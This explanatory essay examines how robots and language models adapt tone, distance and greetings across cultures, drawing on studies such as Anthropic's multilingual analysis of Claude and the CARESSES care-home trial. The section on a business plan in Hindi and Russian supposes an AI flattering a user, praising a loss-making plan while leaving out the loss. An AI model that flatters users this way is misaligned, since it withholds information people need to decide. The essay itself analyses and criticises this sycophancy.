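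Wang and colleagues found that in China, implicit advice changed more decisions. That result comes from a team task and may not hold for warnings, because someone who is already on the stairs has little time to interpret a remark. Hints would need to be tested with people who are busy, in a hurry or hard of hearing before a developer relied on them for warnings anywhere.

The closest recent evidence concerns how a robot replies to instructions. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 people working with a robot that ran on GPT-4o. For some participants, the robot stated what it had understood and asked for confirmation before acting, while for others it acted without doing so. Everyone simulated stocking a grocery shelf and preparing an injection for a critically ill patient.

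Participants reported the least effort when the robot silently did the right thing. When it silently did the wrong thing, they had to notice the mistake and correct it. In interviews, they described the extra talk as more worthwhile when a mistake could harm the patient. The ratings support this only weakly. When the robot had understood correctly, asking for confirmation raised perceived effort by 1.20 on the statistical model's scale in the grocery task and by 0.95 in the medical one. The standard errors for these estimates are 0.002, which looks implausibly small for 32 people, so the interviews are probably the better guide. Six participants also said the stakes hadn't affected them because they knew it was a simulation.

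### Whether the content can stay fixed

A natural reply is that a robot can be both polite and safe by keeping the content of a warning fixed and changing only the wording. Havaldar and colleagues make a similar assumption when they write that the core of a response often stays the same across cultures while the style differs.

One of their own examples shows how easily indirect phrasing can change the content of a message. A storm has damaged a roof that two neighbours share, and one neighbour tells the other. The most direct version states that the storm damaged the roof. The most indirect is "I'm not certain, but I've heard our roof might be affected." This makes the speaker sound unsure of something he knows and presents the damage as a rumour, so his neighbour could reasonably wait until spring to look at it.

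Language can also change what a model recommends. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions from an English-language forum about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues. The models answered in English, in twelve other languages using machine-translated questions, and in English while posing as a native speaker of each of those languages. They also had to choose one of three courses of action, including confrontation (raising the problem directly with the other person or someone in authority) and redirection (a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise).

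| Recommended action (%) | English | Other languages | English, posing as a native speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 34.1 | 28.8 | 32.3 |
| Redirection | 52.0 | 57.6 | 53.4 |
| Disengagement | 13.9 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

At least 6 per cent of the recommendations must have changed between the first two columns, and more if some changes cancelled out. Translation errors may account for part of that. A user who asked in another language was somewhat less likely to be told to confront her boss. Nobody from the language communities judged the advice, so the study can't show which version would serve her better. It does show that developers can't assume a change of language will affect only the tone of the advice.

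Prompts that ask for local manners may carry the same risk. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of translation from English into Japanese, a prompt on Japanese business etiquette includes the line "Direct refusals or confrontations are avoided." That may be good guidance for turning down a supplier, but a model that applied it to a message forbidding staff to enter an unsafe building might soften the ban into something closer to a request.

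Listeners may remember less of a polite message even when it keeps all the facts. Lim and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues with 92 speakers of Arabic or English, in which a robot either said that it didn't know something or apologised first. The Arabic speakers preferred the apology and felt closer to the robot that made it, but politeness seemed to make participants' recall less accurate, which would be a problem for warnings even if people liked them. The result needs repeating, because the "robot" was a mannequin with a screen for a head.

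Indirect advice also requires the speaker to check whether it has worked. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical robot that avoids asking Mrs Yamada, an elderly Japanese woman, direct questions. It mentions that she could have a video call with her family, then watches her face and sees her smile. If the robot misreads her expression, she only misses a call, but if it were hinting at a gas leak, the same mistake could put her in danger.

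The content can stay fixed only if the developer specifies it. For a warning, the developer would specify the danger, how sure the robot is, what to do and how soon. The robot can still choose the form of address, apologise for interrupting or give a reason. "Excuse me, Mrs Yamada, I'm sorry to disturb you. There is a gas leak. Please leave the house now" is polite and leaves nothing to infer. To evaluate such wording, researchers could ask listeners from each group what the danger was, how certain the robot seemed and what they should do, and then see whether they do it.

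## Claude's warmth, deference and candour in twenty languages

Researchers in the robot experiments decided in advance whether the machine would hint or speak plainly, but a chatbot's manner can change with the language of the conversation without anyone having planned it. Anthropic's July 2026 study *Claude’s values across models and languages* found that Claude's replies were warmer in Hindi and Arabic than in English and Russian, even after accounting for differences in what people had asked.

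The study identifies values such as encouragement or accuracy from how Claude replies, whereas a value survey records what people say they value. If a woman shows Claude a poem and Claude praises her imagery before mentioning the uneven rhythm, the reply shows encouragement, regardless of how important Claude would say encouragement is. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly doesn't claim that Claude holds values of its own.

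### From 309,815 conversations to four axes

Anthropic sampled 309,815 anonymised conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, in which the user wanted something with no single right answer, such as advice about a new job or a conflict with a friend. The conversations come from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. They are spread evenly over three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on the service, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language.

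The list of values came from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which found 3,307 values in older Claude models' conversations with users. The 2026 team merged those with similar meanings, leaving 339. Claude then read every conversation and marked each of the 339 as present or absent in its replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user had expressed.

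Some values tend to appear together. Replies that are "warm" are often "encouraging" too, and less often "rigorous". A technique called dimensionality reduction uses such patterns to replace hundreds of labels with a few scores. In a simplified version with invented weights, a reply gets 1 point each for encouragement and positive framing and loses 1 each for accuracy and transparency. A reply that shows the first three of these scores

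1 + 1 − 1 = 1

and so leans slightly towards warmth. In the real version every value has a weight, but most weights are small.

People may ask for different things in different languages, so the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values. In a simple version of this adjustment, if replies to people who want comfort after a break-up usually score 1.5 for warmth, a reply that scores 2 counts as only 0.5 warmer than expected.

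### How the languages differed

The analysis produced four axes. The table lists the languages that Anthropic names at each end.

| Axis | Languages towards the first end | Languages towards the second end | Variation between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian | Largest |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian | Large |
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English | Small |
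| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic | Small |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude showed warmth mostly through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Deference means accommodating what the user wants, while caution means guarding against harm. Depth means explaining thoroughly, and brevity means doing only what the user asked.

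Candour on this axis mostly means that Claude is open about its own mistakes and uncertainty, so the Dutch result is not mainly a measure of the bluntness Dutch speakers are reputed to have. Telling users that they are wrong comes under rigour, where English and Russian lead.

The four axes together capture 15 per cent of the variation between conversations, or more precisely, as The Decoder explains, of the variation that remains after the adjustments. If the 339 labels varied equally and had nothing to do with one another, four axes would capture only about

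4 / 339 = 1.2 per cent

The axes reflect real patterns, but they don't capture most of the ways replies differ. Claude could have the same four scores in two languages and still apologise far more in one of them. The two ends of an axis also aren't always opposites. More warmth tended to come with less rigour, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution.

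The differences between models give an idea of scale. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that a random Sonnet conversation is more deferential than a random Opus one is

Φ(0.38 / √2) = 0.61

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. With no difference between the models, the chance would be 0.50, so a user could easily talk to both for a week without noticing.

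With about 15,500 conversations in each language, the standard error of a language's average is only about 1 / √15,500 = 0.008 standard deviations. A difference between two languages can likewise be statistically significant but too small for anyone to notice. However, a small average difference could also come from a few conversations in which Claude behaved very differently.

The effects of language and model can also add up. Sonnet 4.6, the warmest of the three models, was the default for people using Claude for free, while Opus 4.7, the most likely to criticise, was a paid model, according to The Week. The study weighted the models equally in every language, so if people who write in Hindi mostly use the free service, Claude is probably even warmer to them than the Hindi average suggests.

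### Politeness that belongs to the grammar

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling, so a Claude model was judging its own responses and those of other Claude models. The researchers reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but The Decoder reports that they couldn't rule out some remaining bias.

The translations are a sensible check on Claude's labelling. If Claude finds more warmth in the Hindi version of a conversation than in the English one, the labelling is at fault, because the content is the same. But a translated English conversation keeps many English manners, so the check can't show whether Claude correctly reads the courtesies that a Hindi speaker would have used.

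Some of those courtesies are compulsory. Hindi has three words for "you", which differ in respect and closeness, so Claude can hardly address a user without choosing one. If the labelling model counts the respectful word as polite language, part of the extra warmth measured in Hindi comes only from the grammar.

In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Shrestha (2026) found a related problem in 89,253 texts that 12 models had written in English, French and Chinese. The texts seemed to reflect the culture of their language, but once they were translated, it was much harder to tell which language each had come from, and removing the names made it harder still. Anthropic could translate all the replies into one language and remove names and greetings before labelling them. That would also remove some real manners, so it would make sense to label the original replies too and compare the scores.

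Korean makes the problem easiest to see, because speakers mark their relationship to the listener in the verb ending. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), a paper on customer service in a banking app, describes six speech styles. Four are formal and depend on the two people's social positions, and two are informal and suit people who are fairly close. Two of the formal styles are going out of use.

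An assistant that speaks Korean has to pick one of these styles for nearly every sentence. *LoCar* (2026), a test of assistants in cars, checks whether they keep to the style the developer has set. The researchers first used language models as judges, but these often confused two neighbouring styles that a driver would tell apart at once, the formal *hapsyo* and the softer *haeyo*. "Turn left" is *jwahoejeonhasipsio* in the first and *jwahoejeonhaseyo* in the second.

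The researchers then added a simple program to check the endings, while the language models continued to judge the rest of the conversation, where context matters more. Agreement with human judges rose from 0.69 to 0.94. Evaluations in other languages could easily add a similar check wherever the grammar marks respect openly. The improvement is also a reason to be careful with Anthropic's results for such languages. The judges in *LoCar* were other companies' models, but Claude may make similar mistakes.

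The ending check can't show whether the developer set the right style. A young man might like *haeyo* when he drives alone and prefer *hapsyo* when his boss is in the back seat. Researchers could learn a good deal about this from a questionnaire, because Koreans can say which ending they would want and the endings are easy to quote, whereas nobody could quote the right amount of humour.

### What the study doesn't measure

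Anthropic's method covers written words, not how long a reply takes or how it sounds, so a spoken assistant could use the warmest phrases in the data and still seem reluctant because it paused too long. The labels also record only whether a value is present, so a reply with one gentle correction and a reply with ten can both count as accurate.

A more serious gap is the lack of a human comparison. The Japanese voice models in the study by Ohashi and colleagues paused too much compared with people in real Japanese conversations, but there is no such comparison for Claude's Hindi. We know that Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian, but not whether it is warmer or colder than a helpful Hindi speaker would be.

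Language is also a rough proxy for country. Arabic speakers in Morocco and Iraq share one score in this study. Everyone who writes in English also shares one score, including many Indians who might otherwise have written in Hindi. Indians who write to Claude in Hindi may differ from those who choose English in their age, education or expectations of a machine.

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether users want these differences. It suggests interviewing users about their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, then comparing their answers with the values in Claude's replies. Claude's constitution names warmth, caution and honesty as values but doesn't specify how they should vary between languages.

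### Three possible causes

Anthropic offers several explanations without choosing between them. One is that the training text differs between languages. If most of the available text in a language is professional writing, a model may learn a businesslike manner that its speakers don't use with each other. Another is that speakers of different languages converse differently and Claude has learned their norms. A third is that the training meant to give Claude a consistent character works better in languages with plenty of data, so in other languages Claude keeps more of the manner it learned from general text.

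The first two explanations overlap, because models learn norms mostly from text. They differ on whether that text fairly represents how people treat each other. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, a commentary on the study, product manager hilaryan (2026) argues that some of the variation may reflect genuine norms, but some almost certainly reflects whatever text developers happened to collect. That is plausible, though nobody has yet shown it for Claude.

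A language can bring real norms with it, since the models tested on taarof followed it much more often when prompted in Persian. The effect of language also doesn't seem specific to one company. *Clash of Languages* (Wang, 2026) tested 11 models from five countries on 14 political and social topics in 16 languages. What the models presented as neutral varied, and language explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. The average of the other ten models also predicted each model's pattern fairly well (mean correlation 0.61).

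Such a shared pattern points to the languages, or to text that all developers use, more than to one company's character training. But a neutral position on immigration is different from a friendly tone, so researchers would need to score other companies' models on warmth and rigour before drawing that conclusion here.

A weak command of a language seems unlikely to make Claude warmer in it. Anthropic's *multilingual support* page reports 2025 models' scores on a translated test of general knowledge as percentages of their English scores. One model scored 97.2% in Indonesian, 96.9% in Arabic, 96.7% in Hindi, 96.4% in Korean and 96.2% in Japanese. If a poorer grasp of a language made Claude warmer, it should be at least as warm in Korean and Japanese, which are almost certainly among the 20 languages, as in Hindi and Arabic, but Anthropic names neither Korean nor Japanese among the warmest.

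However, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model's skill in a language doesn't guarantee that it suits the speakers' culture. Character training could still have had less effect in Hindi than in English, and a test of general knowledge wouldn't show this.

Anthropic could separate the explanations by comparing versions of Claude from before and after character training. If the difference between Hindi and Russian appears only afterwards, uneven training is the likely cause. If it is already there beforehand, it comes from the text. Anthropic could also ask native speakers of both languages to answer the same requests for advice. If the Hindi speakers' replies are warmer than the Russian speakers' by about as much as Claude's are, Claude has probably learned a real norm from the text. If not, it has probably learned a habit from the text that its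 users don't share.

Both comparisons need identical requests. Anthropic's controls cover what users asked for and the values they expressed, but perhaps not every greeting, joke or kind word. Sonnet 4.6 often mirrors the user's tone and formality, so some of the warmth in Arabic may be a response to warmer messages from users.

A writer for the magazine The Argument tested whether models' opinions vary by language, using a design that would also work for manners. Human translators put value questions, some of them phrased as requests for advice, into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. The writer then asked three models each question three times per language, which helps to separate the effect of language from a model's ordinary inconsistency. The writer concluded that language probably doesn't shape how these models think. Even if that is right, language could still shape how they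 treat people.

### A business plan in Hindi and in Russian

Anthropic illustrates the practical risk with a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who each ask Claude, in their own language, what it thinks of an identical business plan. They may come away with different impressions of the plan's quality. The Week describes this as something the company observed, but in the study it is only a hypothetical example.

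Suppose the plan is for a lunch delivery service, and each meal sells for 120 rupees but costs 130 to cook and deliver. In Russian, Claude points out that the business would lose 10 rupees on every sale and asks where the cost estimate comes from. In Hindi, it could greet the woman kindly, praise her menu and then tell her about the 10-rupee loss. Or it could praise the menu and suggest that she might look at her prices again at some point.

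Both Hindi replies are warmer than the Russian one, but only the second leaves out something she needs to know. The warmth score may not distinguish them. On the simplified scale from earlier, suppose the Russian reply shows accuracy and transparency and scores −2. The first Hindi reply keeps both and adds encouragement and positive framing, while the second shows encouragement and some accuracy about the menu:

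first Hindi reply: 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0
second Hindi reply: 1 − 1 = 0

Anthropic would have to look at the separate labels to find out which kind of reply Hindi speakers get. If accuracy is as common in Hindi as in Russian and encouragement is more common, Claude has mostly added courtesy. If accuracy is rarer, some users are probably missing criticism. A higher score for deference in Arabic could likewise mean more accommodation or fewer warnings.

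Deference and flattery differ in what the assistant gives way on. If the woman wants to open in June although September would be easier, Claude can defer to her, because it is her business. But she can't decide whether 120 is less than 130, so an assistant that calls the plan sound to please her is flattering her. Respect is compatible with frankness. In Korean, for instance, a speaker can give the news about the 10 rupees in the most formal style without changing a figure.

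One defence of the warmer style is that Hindi speakers may know that praise is customary and discount it. They might then reach the same view of the plan as a Russian reader. This is possible, but conventional praise has a cost even if nobody takes it literally. Suppose that 30 plans in 100 are good. One adviser calls 40 of them promising and another calls 90 promising, and both include all the good ones. The probability that a "promising" plan is good is then

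first adviser: 30 / 40 = 75 per cent
second adviser: 30 / 90 = 33 per cent

A reader who knows the second adviser's habits isn't deceived but learns almost nothing, because the probability was already 30 per cent. The adviser can make up for this by being specific about the faults, so praise does most harm when it replaces those details.

AI developers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. A test for it could check whether Claude speaks frankly and praises ideas only as much as they deserve. Separate results for each language would show directly whether Claude's warmth in Hindi comes with more flattery.

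The criteria would need some care, though. Proportionate praise seems a fair standard in any language, but frankness is harder to judge because a grader used to English might miss a criticism that a Hindi speaker would recognise. hilaryan warns that giving every language the rigour of English would itself be a bias. That warning is reasonable about tone, but it doesn't justify giving Hindi speakers less information.

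A better test would measure what readers understood. Researchers could give Hindi and Russian speakers Claude's feedback on the same flawed plan, then ask them to list its faults and estimate its chance of success. A separate group in each country should judge the plan without feedback, in case people in one country are more optimistic about new businesses anyway. If the Hindi readers notice the loss on each meal as often as the Russian readers do, and their estimates fall as far below those of their country's no-feedback group, then the extra warmth has not obscured the criticism.

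## How close robots stand and how they greet people

People react to a robot before it speaks. One visitor may step back if it stops half a metre away, while another may find it rude if it greets her from across the room. Few people can state the right distance, but one research team was able to measure it at least partly with a questionnaire that had people mark a drawing.

### Marking a distance on a drawing

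In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) surveyed 8,943 people in 42 countries. Respondents saw two human figures at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 220 cm and imagined being one of them. They marked how close the other figure could come while they still felt comfortable talking, and did this once each for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person.

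The average distance people preferred to keep from strangers ranged from about 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania, with England near the middle at about a metre (Jarrett, 2017, *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*). The gap between Argentina and Romania is wider than Hall's entire intimate zone.

Romania's figure comes from only 56 people, 48 of them women. The small sample is a bigger concern than the surplus of women, which should have raised the Romanian average by only about a centimetre, because women across the study wanted strangers just 3.7 cm further away than men did.

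A robot that used a single distance for each country would also stand at the wrong distance from some people. Romanians kept strangers further away than people from any other country in the study did, but let close people come to about 50 cm, one of the smallest distances in the study. Across the whole sample, the distances for strangers correlated at 0.69 with those for acquaintances, but at only 0.38 with those for close people.

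Hall divided the world into contact cultures, which stand close and touch more, and noncontact cultures, but this division was a poor guide to the distances people preferred. He counted Arab countries as contact cultures, yet Saudi Arabia was one of the three countries that kept strangers furthest away. Sorokowska and colleagues also found no sign that an index of collectivism predicted the distances, but temperature did. In a country 10 degrees warmer, people wanted strangers about 8 cm closer and people they were close to about 13 cm further away. The researchers offer several explanations but no firm one.

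People in the same country differ a good deal too. The 614 Croatians in the study kept strangers at 109 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 29 cm, according to *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* If their answers follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen Croatians differ on average by

1.13 × 29 = 33 cm

That is more than half the gap between Argentina and Romania. Some of it probably comes from careless marking, but a robot that used only a visitor's nationality would still often stop at the wrong distance.

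The figures may also be out of date, because the researchers collected them in 2013. Croy, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 and social distancing*, compared a survey from two years before the pandemic with one from May and June 2021. Preferred distances had grown in every country, and by 54 per cent worldwide. They may have shrunk again since, so a developer who stored a table of national distances would need to keep checking it.

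### Drawings and real distances

The drawing shows that a well-designed questionnaire can capture some nonverbal norms. Respondents didn't have to describe the distance or estimate it in centimetres, and they could answer in much the same way in any language. But they were imagining a conversation, and Sorokowska and colleagues warn that preferences may differ from behaviour. In the pandemic study, respondents who wanted more distance than people had before the pandemic also reported more touching, which the researchers had not expected.

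Researchers can measure behaviour more directly with a stop-distance test. *Association of Chronic Low Back Pain With Personal Space Regulation* describes a version in which an unfamiliar experimenter starts three metres away and walks slowly towards the participant. The experimenter stops at the distance the participant would normally keep from a stranger, then continues until the participant feels uncomfortable. Afterwards they swap roles. The participant experiences the other person's approach, but both know that it is a test. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* explains that researchers sometimes avoid this problem by having an assistant stand too close to people who don't know they are in a study, and recording how they react.

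Findings about robots also depend on the method. In the online study *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014), 181 people watched videos of a virtual robot. Lim and colleagues report that 86 were American, 66 Argentinian and 29 Chinese. Participants preferred that the robot stay out of people's intimate space, as they would expect of a person. Compared with the Americans, the Chinese participants considered closer approaches appropriate, while the Argentinians' ratings were more like the Americans'.

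This result is the opposite of what we would expect from Hall's groups, since he counted Latin Americans among the contact cultures and Asians among the noncontact ones. It also fits poorly with the drawing study, where Argentinians let strangers come closest. The study had only 29 Chinese participants, recruited online, so the result is weak evidence about China. It is a better reason to doubt that developers can apply distances between people to robots.

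*Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots* (Eresha, Häring and colleagues, 2013), a study from Augsburg University in Germany, measured where 12 Arab and 12 German participants stood in relation to two Nao robots, each 56 cm tall. Each participant placed one robot beside the other for an imaginary friendly chat. In a second task, they placed the robot again and then joined the conversation themselves.

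| Average distance (cm) | Arab participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Between the robots, chatting alone | 40 | 42 |
| Between the robots, with the participant present | 60 | 59 |
| Between the participant and the robots | 66 | 86 |

The two groups differed only in where they put themselves, so they apparently didn't expect the robots to follow Arab or German manners with each other. Individuals also varied within each group. If the distances follow bell curves with the standard deviations the researchers report, a random German would stand further away than a random Arab about 73 per cent of the time, so guessing from culture alone who would stand further away would be wrong more than one time in four.

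The researchers then had the robots approach the participants, who were mostly the same people as before. The robots chatted in gibberish, looked at the participant, walked over and stopped either 65 or 85 cm away. In both groups, half preferred the closer robots and half the more distant ones. Half of the participants hadn't noticed that the distance changed. Some were distracted because the robots sometimes looked away at the wrong moment, and two Germans thought the robots were planning an attack.

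Of the 12 participants who noticed the difference and had a preference, nine chose the distance typical of their own group. Chance alone would produce a result of nine or more about 7 per cent of the time, and the researchers picked out this subgroup only after finding no effect in the full sample. Preference was more clearly related to anxiety about robots, as participants who preferred the closer robots had been less anxious beforehand, whatever their culture.

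Arab participants stood closer to a small robot than Germans did, while Saudis who marked their preferred distance on a drawing kept strangers further away than almost anyone else. These results needn't conflict, because a stranger is different from a toy-sized robot and "Arab" covers many countries. But to set the distance for a particular robot, a developer would do better to measure how close people from the intended group walk up to it, and then how close they let it come to them, than to choose between published averages.

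### When to keep one's distance

The right distance is a default that the situation can override. If a hiker is stuck in mud, a companion who keeps a polite distance of 1.2 metres is no help, and one who rushes in may get stuck too. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) uses this scene to test whether vision-language models, which process images as well as text, understand norms that depend on physical surroundings. The best answer is for the companion to get to dry ground first and help from there.

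The test has 1,853 questions about short first-person videos. It covers seven kinds of norm, including personal space, safety, privacy and politeness. For each clip, a model must pick the most appropriate of five next actions and the best justification for it. People got both right 92.4 per cent of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 39.8. Always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3. When Rezaei and colleagues withheld the video, Gemini's score fell to 22.1, so it couldn't guess the answers from the wording alone.

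The researchers attribute over 70 per cent of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the scene. *EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a more specific weakness. In a pilot with 543 of the questions, models often chose an extra option if it described something happening in the video, whereas an unrelated extra option had little effect. They seem to confuse what somebody in the scene is doing with what the camera wearer should do.

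The high human score is partly due to how the researchers made the test. Two people checked each question, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand because they wanted answers that people agree on. That makes sense for a test with one right answer per question, but it tends to exclude norms that differ between cultures. The researchers would probably have dropped a question about whether standing 80 cm from a stranger is too close.

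Newer models still have trouble when they have to act. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 everyday tasks in a simulated world. Models could complete each task politely or impolitely. For example, a model could reach a bin across the road by using the crosswalk or by walking straight through the traffic lane. The models got each task once with no reminder, once with a general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, and once with the specific rule.

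| Followed the norm (%) | No reminder | General reminder | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven kinds of task | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |
| Giving way to someone | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Going up to someone before speaking to them | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 |
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |

Without a reminder, the models achieved the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. They evidently knew more about the norms than they used. Models score much higher when researchers only ask them to judge behaviour. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), the older GPT-4o judged 92.5 per cent of cases correctly from images, though the test covered only five norms.

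The low scores partly depend on what counts as the task. In the dishes scenario, the model is told only that it is hungry and wants to eat the bread on the table. A model that eats the bread and stops has done what it was told, and many people would leave the plate until later. Entering a friend's parents' bedroom without asking is more clearly a mistake.

When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro five rules retrieved from a database of over 150,000 social norms, its compliance rose only from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent. When they instead described the relevant parts of the scene, such as the people already standing in line, compliance rose to 67.1 per cent. They conclude that the main difficulty is noticing what matters in a scene. That seems right, though some of the descriptions hinted too strongly at the answer. The one for private rooms, for example, told the model to consider whether it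 should enter.

*Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) reports a related pattern. Language models struggled with norms about everyday physical tasks unless the researchers supplied the norm. A robot therefore needs more than a written list of local manners. It also has to recognise from what it sees when two people are talking and shouldn't be interrupted.

None of these tests measures how close a robot should stand. In NormAct, a model can choose to walk over to a person, but the simulation handles the movement, so a model that would stop at 40 cm and one that would stop at 140 cm would get the same score. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their norms aren't universal.

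### A bow, a namaste or a nod

Greetings are easier to ask about than distances. Most people can say whether they would bow, shake hands or nod, and a designer can put the answers in a table.

Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026), in *S.E.A.G.R*, built a prototype robot that reads a visitor's conference badge, looks up their nationality and chooses a greeting to match. It bows to a Japanese visitor, makes the namaste gesture for an Indian visitor and invites an American to shake hands. If it can't match the badge, it nods and says hello. It estimates mood, but never culture, from a visitor's face, and makes its gestures about a third smaller for someone who looks stressed.

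The prototype uses the same distances for everyone. It greets anyone between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away and steps back if they come closer than 0.5 metres. It would stay put 80 cm from an Argentinian or a Romanian, although the average Romanian in the drawing study would want another 60 cm.

The researchers haven't tested the robot with users. They also point out that its table lists how people of a certain nationality greet each other, but nobody asked them how they want a robot to greet them. A robot that presses its hands together for every Indian visitor could seem patronising. The gesture may also not suit the person, since an Indian engineer at an international conference may be greeting everyone else with a handshake.

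Hussain and colleagues suggest letting people choose a greeting when they register. Where there is no registration, the robot could start with a neutral greeting and adapt to the response, as customer service workers do. That sounds better than the table. A nod and a hello will rarely delight or offend anyone, and the visitor can then show the robot what she prefers by bowing or holding out her hand.

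### Pepper in the care home

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested a robot with cultural knowledge in eight care homes in England and one in Japan in 2019. Residents aged 65 and over were randomly divided into three groups. One group got Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, with knowledge of the resident's culture. Another got a Pepper with more limited software, and the third got only usual care. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, in which they could talk to it, play games, listen to music or call relatives.

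The first robot was told in advance whether a resident identified as English, Indian or Japanese. With an English resident, it would wave and bring up football, Hollywood films or the Second World War. The limited robot had general knowledge and had to guess, so it might bow to the same man and ask whether he enjoyed sumo wrestling. Both robots stored his answers and adjusted to them in the second week.

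The researchers had hoped for 15 residents from each culture, but the trial was completed by 15 English, 15 Indian and only three Japanese residents. The Indian residents lived in England and spoke English with the robot, so a system that relied on country or language would have treated them as English. The researchers avoided that mistake by asking people which culture they identified with. The three Japanese residents were spread over three groups, which is too few people to show whether the robot suits Japan.

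The table gives the averages for two scores from a standard health questionnaire. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The second reflects how much emotional problems kept people from their usual activities.

| | Robot with cultural knowledge (12 people) | Limited robot (11) | Usual care (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing, before | 83.0 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Emotional wellbeing, after | 89.3 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
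| Usual activities, before | 86.1 | 87.9 | 73.3 |
| Usual activities, after | 90.3 | 60.6 | 53.3 |

Emotional wellbeing improved significantly in the first group compared with usual care (p = 0.019). The difference between the two changes is

6.3 − (−15.2) = 21.5 points

About 70 per cent of that comes from the decline among residents without a robot. Their scores were much more spread out at the end than at the start, which suggests that a few people got a lot worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get a robot. The researchers also tested 12 outcomes in this comparison, so one significant result would not be very surprising even if the robot made no difference.

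This comparison can't show whether cultural knowledge helped, because the first group also had a robot to talk to and the usual-care group didn't. Only a comparison between the two robot groups can isolate the effect of cultural knowledge. The group with the culturally informed robot did better on both scores, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two robot groups on any outcome. For the activities score, p was 0.066. For overall mental health, the text gives 0.065, but a table in the same paper lists that figure under the comparison with usual care. The researchers report no test between the two robot groups for emotional wellbeing, the trial's main positive finding.

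Residents hardly seemed to notice the difference, either. They rated their robot's cultural competence from 0 to 28 without knowing which version they had. After two weeks, the robot with cultural knowledge averaged 22.4 and the limited one 21.3. With groups this small, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, so the 1.1-point gap could easily be chance. The limited robot's rating had also risen slightly more since the first week (by 1.8 points against 1.6), although the researchers describe the other robot as having improved more.

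The trial's results are therefore consistent with cultural knowledge helping a good deal or not at all. They give cautious support to the idea that a robot visitor can benefit people in care homes, or at least the third of eligible residents who agreed to take part and finished. The researchers describe the trial as exploratory and call for larger ones.

A larger trial should also include a neutral comparison, such as a third robot that makes no guesses and simply asks residents what they would like to talk about. The limited robot guessed from other people's cultures, so if English residents prefer a robot that mentions football to one that mentions sumo, the reason may only be that they dislike bad guesses. If the robot with cultural knowledge did better than the third robot, the case for building in such knowledge would be much stronger.

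The trial also provides little evidence about tacit norms, because most of the cultural knowledge in the examples concerns topics of conversation, which an ordinary questionnaire could cover. The wave and the bow are exceptions, but the robot changed its greeting and its topics together, so the effect of the greeting can't be separated from that of the topics.

### Starting with the group and learning the person

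The robot's method is more promising than the trial's results. *The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020) explains that the robot uses a resident's culture to make its first guesses about her. It might start by offering to talk with an American about baseball. If she says she dislikes baseball and prefers rugby, it becomes more likely to bring up rugby next time. The robot stores its knowledge as a network of probabilities that link related topics, so one answer can change several guesses.

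The limited robot lacked those links. If an English resident said he liked sumo, the robot with cultural knowledge would guess that he might like other Japanese things too, while the limited robot would only remember the sumo. The links save time when the guess is right. But a man who likes sumo because he used to wrestle may have no interest in Japanese music, and the robot would then have replaced one stereotype with another.

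A robot could learn a person's preferred distance in a similar way. Suppose it meets a Croatian woman and starts from the Croatian average of 109 cm, with a standard deviation of 29. She moves it to 70 cm. She might choose a slightly different spot on another day, so give that observation a standard deviation of 15 cm (an invented figure). If both follow bell curves, the best estimate weights each number by how precise it is:

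weight of her choice = 29² / (29² + 15²) = 0.79
new estimate = 0.21 × 109 + 0.79 × 70 = 78 cm

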